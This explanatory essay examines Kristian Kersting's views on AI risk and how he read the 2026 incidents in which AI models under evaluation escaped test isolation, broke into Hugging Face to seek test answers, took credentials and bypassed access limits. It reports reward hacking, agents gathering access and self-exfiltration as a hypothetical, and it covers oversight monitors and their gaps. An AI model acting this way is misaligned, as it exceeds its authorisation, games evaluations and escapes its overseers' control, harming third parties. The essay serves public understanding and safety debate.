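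By August 2026 Kersting's complaint had changed. At the second Science Media Center Germany briefing, he worried that Germans talk too much about risks of any kind and so miss the benefits. He compared the country to 84 million national football coaches commenting from the touchline, and said he would rather play. In 2023 he had wanted more attention for present problems, but now he also asked whether those problems were getting worse, and suggested that gender bias in the models might be decreasing. Hoes and Gilardi's results are of little use in judging this newer complaint, because it isn't specifically about extinction.

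### Musk, Q* and the marketing of alignment

Kersting's suspicions about motive are easiest to understand in Musk's case. He found it strange that Musk had wanted a six-month pause and then, six months later, suddenly had a system of his own. The timing was roughly right, since Musk registered his company xAI in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, and announced its chatbot Grok in early November. Musk technically kept to the letter, which covered systems more powerful than GPT-4. By xAI's own figures, the first Grok was weaker. But it does look odd that he called for a pause while preparing to compete.

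Kersting called Q*, OpenAI's rumoured breakthrough, "the next lovely sales hit". When the moderator pressed him, he refused to discuss an algorithm when outsiders knew only the two symbols in its name, and said he might as well talk about Z*. He added that if it was Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards, with a bit of search, then Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero had already done that. Hoos called the rumours "marketing hot air" and wanted to see what the algorithm could do. He worried that more and more important research was happening in closed laboratories, where outsiders can't check it.

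They were right to ask for evidence, but Q* was more than marketing. Press reports later linked it to o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that works through a problem step by step before answering. In any case, Q* has little bearing on extinction warnings. A company that exaggerates what its product can do wants customers and investors, but it doesn't follow that people who call such products dangerous are trying to sell something.

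Heesen tried to make that connection. She said companies use the word "alignment" to gain authority over a discussion that ethicists and computer scientists have been having for years. In her account, OpenAI imagines a malicious superintelligence and then supplies the tools for dealing with it, which she called a great marketing gag. In her view, the companies pay little attention to established work on fairness and accountability. They treat ethics as a problem that better machine learning could solve, she thought, when somebody also has to ask who benefits from a system and whom it harms.

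Heesen is right to ask who benefits, since a model that does exactly what its developers want can still be bad for everyone else. But alignment and present harms overlap more than she suggested. Liwicki had just told the journalists that OpenAI uses human feedback, the basic alignment method, to reduce bias, and that earlier versions of ChatGPT had favoured Americans over some Africans. Heesen also said that AI systems already have a certain autonomy and can get out of control, and she wanted strict product testing for that reason.

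In 2026 Andreas Dengel, a managing director at DFKI, raised a similar suspicion about Altman, who had announced that "we are now in the singularity". In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, Dengel pointed out that such statements attract investment, especially before a planned stock-market listing. Kersting made much the same point about listings that August. However, the two are colleagues at DFKI, and Dengel was writing about a boast rather than a warning.

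### Scientists who also warn

Von Wendt answered the claim about motive. He earned a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups, and writes novels about AI risks under the name Karl Olsberg. He told Heil that he understood why people distrust Musk and Altman. He also suspected them of acting out of commercial interest or self-importance, since they were doing everything they could to bring the danger about. But he pointed out that more than 200 well-known scientists, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, had signed the CAIS statement too. He would prefer people to discuss the arguments rather than speculate about motives.

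The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories supports him, though not every scientist on it was independent. It includes professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology and who had no AI model to sell, but also scientists employed by AI companies, such as Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

A later appeal separates the two groups better. In October 2025 more than 700 people, including Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did not sign, according to a newsletter item reposted in *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development* on Stephen's Lighthouse. The heads of the AI laboratories at three of these companies had signed the 2023 statement, which required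 nothing of them. The leaders' absence from the 2025 appeal fits Kersting's suspicion of the companies, but it's hard to see how a call to ban their most ambitious product could be advertising for them.

Von Wendt's own argument can be judged without trusting him. He compares an AI system to a builder. The customer may fail to say exactly what he wants, the builder may prefer to do less work, and the defects may not show for years. He thinks these problems are worse with AI, because people understand it less well and can't take it to court. He also argues that a system that makes long-term plans would have a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its goal, because it couldn't reach that goal once it was off. This responds to Heesen, who wondered why a superintelligence should be malicious, since on von Wendt's account it needn't be.

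He considers this conflict almost inevitable, which goes too far. Developers can also train a system to accept being switched off, though they have to test whether that works. But his novel sales don't affect whether his argument is right.

### The same standard for everyone

Kersting has interests too, and he disclosed one in his closing statement in 2023, when he told the journalists that he was an investor in Aleph Alpha, a developer of large language models. He mentioned it so that nobody would misunderstand him afterwards. Von Wendt noted with disapproval that the German government had been trying to exempt such models from the AI Act's rules, which an investor might well have welcomed. Kersting nevertheless supported regulation, though he didn't say whether the rules should cover these models. In 2026 he complained that unresolved legal questions were delaying the release of a language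 model he had helped to develop.

Hoos stood to gain from the debate too. In his Humboldt Foundation interview about why he had signed the pause letter, he also called for a publicly funded European AI centre costing about 10 billion euros. At the briefing, Kersting similarly asked for a place in Europe to build open models, and he invited the journalists to visit hessian.AI. Both men work in a field that would benefit from more government spending.

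Almost everyone has some interest at stake, so an interest alone is not enough reason to dismiss a person's views. Interests matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word for something, as they did with Q*. Anyone can examine the case for extinction risk, or Kersting's case against worrying about AGI, without knowing about anyone's investments.

### German critics who name him

Published German criticism that names Kersting is hard to find on this subject. In the interview, von Wendt criticized the columnist Sascha Lobo for calling scientists who warn of extinction "useful idiots", which he found arrogant. Much of what von Wendt says also applies to Kersting's argument, but he doesn't mention Kersting, so he shouldn't be counted as a personal critic.

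The researchers who have directly contradicted Kersting did so on panels with him. In 2023, Hoos disagreed with him about whether to act on the risk of AGI before it is close. In August 2026, Geiping said Kersting's objection to the word "motivation" was partly a question of semantics and didn't matter much for what the models do.

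## How he reads the AI incidents of 2026

Geiping and Kersting were arguing about "motivation" because earlier that summer, AI models being tested at two American companies had got into other organisations' computer systems.

### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation and broke into parts of the company's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks they exchanged messages about were among those 198. The break-in did not improve the models' scores. Most of the models already had an answer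 that OpenAI's marking program would have accepted, but their written reasoning shows that they were preparing for a stricter one.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search found a fourth case, from January.

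In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute reported the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Kersting's reading

At the Science Media Center Germany briefing on 25 August, the moderator first asked Kersting whether language models could seriously harm society. He said they could, but also that they could do a great deal of good, often through the same ability. A model that helps a beginner program can help someone else write malware. He accepted that systems which carry out many steps are more likely to behave in unforeseen ways, and that people need to be careful when they take themselves out of the loop. He wanted neither euphoria nor alarmism, because he doubted that the good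 and the bad could be completely separated.

He then brought up the incidents himself. He thought "breaking out" was too human a term, since it suggests that a system knows it is locked in. He also pointed out that in many of these cases the developers had turned the safeguards far down. Later he compared the incidents to a crash test in which a car goes through the wall and hits a spectator. He said everyone would then ask whether the safety precautions had been right rather than marvel at how capable the car was, and he complained that the press hardly asked this about AI.

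He is partly right about the press. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, used the sort of language he objects to, while Altman, in the statement she quotes, referred only to "a significant security incident". But Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had raised the question of how laboratories secure their tests, nearly four weeks before Kersting spoke.

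Kersting also asked the journalists to remember that companies preparing to list on the stock market want to make money. He had also suspected commercial motives in 2023, but this time he added that he didn't want to allege they played a role everywhere. Lauscher welcomed OpenAI's openness and found the companies' descriptions realistic. But she noted that such reports bring publicity and don't come from an independent body, and she called for more independent tests.

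Their caution is reasonable, and the phrase "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" in OpenAI's first notice about the incident (OpenAI, 2026) sounds like marketing. But publicity can't be the whole explanation. Hugging Face had already made the incident public, and OpenAI put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the day after the briefing.

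### Lowered safeguards, but no order to escape

Kersting was right about the safeguards at both companies. OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters it uses for customers. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running during these tests either. Anthropic had also left off its usual filters and monitoring, although its models kept their ordinary safety training. Both companies wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

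He went further when he interrupted Geiping. According to the machine transcript, he said that Anthropic had explicitly told its models to try to get out, and he connected this with the Hugging Face case. The companies' accounts don't support him. The Hugging Face case involved OpenAI's models, which the company had asked to attack software inside an environment meant to contain them.

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and find hidden information, and the instructions set no limits on where to look. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. The company does use its models to look for weaknesses in its test environments, and Kersting may have been thinking of that. OpenAI's full account came out a day too late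 for Kersting to use, but both companies had published these basic facts in July.

The mistake matters because a model that escapes when asked to is following instructions. In OpenAI's case nobody asked, and the company itself describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

### How far the crash test fits

Much of the evidence supports Kersting's comparison. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related problem in early July didn't know how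 significant it was.

However, the models found flaws that nobody knew about and used them to get through isolation that OpenAI had tested, whereas a car doesn't search a wall for weak spots. The comparison fits Anthropic's cases better, because in those cases someone had left a way out open.

Even so, Anthropic later put more of the blame on the models. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it had also named two alignment problems. The models had apparently explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

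Anthropic then tested one possible cause by training a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model without the extra training misbehaved less. In the crash test analogy, two cars behaved differently in front of the same wall, so an inspector would have to examine the car as well.

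Later incidents are harder to blame on hacking tests run with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers the company's own use of Claude as well as its tests. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and rated these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

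### Motivation and intermediate goals

Geiping explained that he spoke of motivation because companies had come to rely much more on reinforcement learning over the previous two years. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for solving them, which can produce a model that prioritizes solving the problem over considering what is allowed. He described a record from the British institute in which a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation, noticed that its surroundings looked like the real internet, and carried on because it could earn points.

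Kersting objected that motivation implies self-interest, and so a kind of self-awareness that AI has not reached. He immediately weakened this claim by adding that nobody knows. He thought people were talking as if a system sat around wondering which security hole to exploit that day. He joked that a system has no employer, so it wouldn't decide tomorrow to move to another one.

Geiping conceded that "motivation" might be the wrong word, but argued that a system with a task will pursue intermediate goals that help it finish, and that internet access was one of them. Lauscher agreed partly with each side. She distinguished autonomy from will and consciousness. In her sense, a model is autonomous if it has tools and a task and can work out for itself which actions to take.

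Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, which favours Kersting. OpenAI's case supports him less clearly. Some of its agents (language models with tools and a task to carry out over many steps) stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and login details that might be useful to the group. Others refused to take part. None of this shows self-interest or awareness, but Hugging Face had to do the same cleanup regardless of motive. The argument for extinction risk doesn't need motivation in Kersting's sense either. Von Wendt's version, for example, requires only that staying switched on helps a system reach whatever goal it has.

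Kersting had warned of the underlying problem in September 2025, ten months before the break-in. TU Darmstadt reported that he described "reward hacking", in which a model learns to trick the reward system without solving the task. He compared it to a taxi driver who takes detours to charge a higher fare. OpenAI later named reward hacking as a primary driver of the Hugging Face incident.

### Ability, deployment and loss of control

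Lauscher thought the risk came from combining a model's ability with a particular use, and she doubted that greater ability alone made models riskier. A few years ago nobody would have given a language model internet access and thousands of tools, or set it hacking tasks that gave it a reason to leave its test environment. When Kersting asked whether anyone had measured a growing risk, she agreed that the benefits were growing too, but she thought the consequences now reached further.

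Geiping insisted that the incidents did depend on the models' ability. Models from six months earlier could work on a task for perhaps a few hours, he said, while the new ones could search for weaknesses for days or weeks. His argument is convincing for OpenAI's case, where the models had to find unknown flaws, but less so for Anthropic's, where basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords were enough and the earliest known break-in dates from January.

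He also cited the model's ability to explain the poor precautions that Kersting complained about. Half a year earlier, he said, hardly anyone had thought that a model could break such an isolated environment, so OpenAI had perhaps bought a cheaper one than it should have. If he is right, the weak precautions Kersting questioned are connected to the ability that amazed the public, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

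There are now some measurements of the kind Kersting wanted. OpenAI found that rates of forbidden probing and unauthorised communication between agents rose during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face case. But these figures describe one company's training and can't show whether the risk to society is growing. Anthropic's three July cases hint at an improvement, since only the newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but the company warned against concluding much from three cases.

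The moderator asked Geiping what a loss of control would look like. He described a model that copies itself onto a rented server, so that its developers lose track of it. He stressed that this was hypothetical and that nobody had yet lost a model, but he called it a question for the coming year. He added that none of the summer's incidents had caused any damage, which seems to understate the harm, given the stolen login details and private data. OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. But it had rebuilt the affected system in early July without realising what the agents were using it for, and they were soon communicating through it again.

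### Knowing how to build a weapon

When the conversation turned to biological weapons, Geiping explained that developers can't easily keep dangerous knowledge out of a model because it overlaps with the basic biology that medicine needs, and because a model with internet access can look up what it never learned. Kersting replied that knowing how to make a weapon is different from being able to make one. Even if he knew how to build a bomb, he said, he wouldn't know where to do it. He added that a model has no arms or legs, and no oven for the pizza he often uses as an example. He saw this as good news because governments can use fairly traditional regulation to control where people may use such systems.

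This is a real obstacle for a model acting alone, and laboratories and suppliers are sensible places for controls. It is less reassuring if the model is advising a person who has a laboratory and can do the physical work. It also does not apply to hacking, the kind of harm the journalists had come to ask about, because a system that knows how to hack can often do so directly.

### His remedies

Kersting could not understand why anyone who feared a system might do something wrong should be allowed to connect it to the internet. He wanted such systems kept in proper test environments, and Geiping agreed that pulling the plug was a perfectly workable low-tech solution. Anthropic has since moved in this direction. At the end of August, it asked outside testers to work without internet access by default, check the isolation before every test and make sure the tasks can be solved. Southern (2026)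 reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October.

He also wanted people to stop treating AI as one huge, usually American, model. A system that runs a factory machine may not need to know any biology. Developers can use a large model in a secure environment to train small, specialised ones, which companies then run locally. He wanted Europe to build its own expertise through open models. He said his team could correct errors in its model as they appeared because it had published the code.

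Specialised models would address some of the danger, since they know less and have access to less. Open models can both help and harm safety. Hugging Face used them to reconstruct the attack, but OpenAI expects them to reach comparable hacking abilities soon, and developers can't recall a model once others have downloaded it.

Kersting proposed combining written rules with neural networks, and gave his group's LlavaGuard as an example. But he said rules can achieve only so much, because anyone who tries to write down all the conditions under which a car starts will find that the list keeps getting longer. He thought people shouldn't expect teaching machines right from wrong to be easier than teaching children or students. Lauscher found that analogy less useful than asking whether people can state their own values consistently.

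LlavaGuard checks images, so it would not have stopped the break-ins. A more relevant safeguard is the monitor that Anthropic now asks its testers to use. It compares a model's actions with the limits set for the test and ends the run if the model exceeds them. The monitor can be based on rules or on another model.

### The German AI safety institute

Kersting also wanted an independent German institute to examine such systems. Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, had made the same demand in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*. The government had already agreed by the time of the briefing, with the National Security Council making the decision on 8 June, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). Kersting said he believed there was a decision and focused on the location, which he thought should have the necessary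 expertise.

The institute had started work in Berlin by 31 August, six days after the briefing and without any ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The federal ministries for digital affairs and the interior set it up together, as invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) notes. The federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency form its core, according to heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026). It is not yet the independent body Kersting asked for. Pralle and colleagues describe its beginnings as "virtual", and its legal form was still unsettled when they wrote.

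Kersting cited Britain as proof that such an institute works well. Three weeks earlier, the British institute had reported the test in which Mythos 5 acted without permission on the internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* explains that testers take such risks because testing a model with fewer safeguards and more tools can reveal abilities that ordinary tests would miss. If the German institute runs tests of this kind, it will need the same precautions that Kersting expects of the companies.
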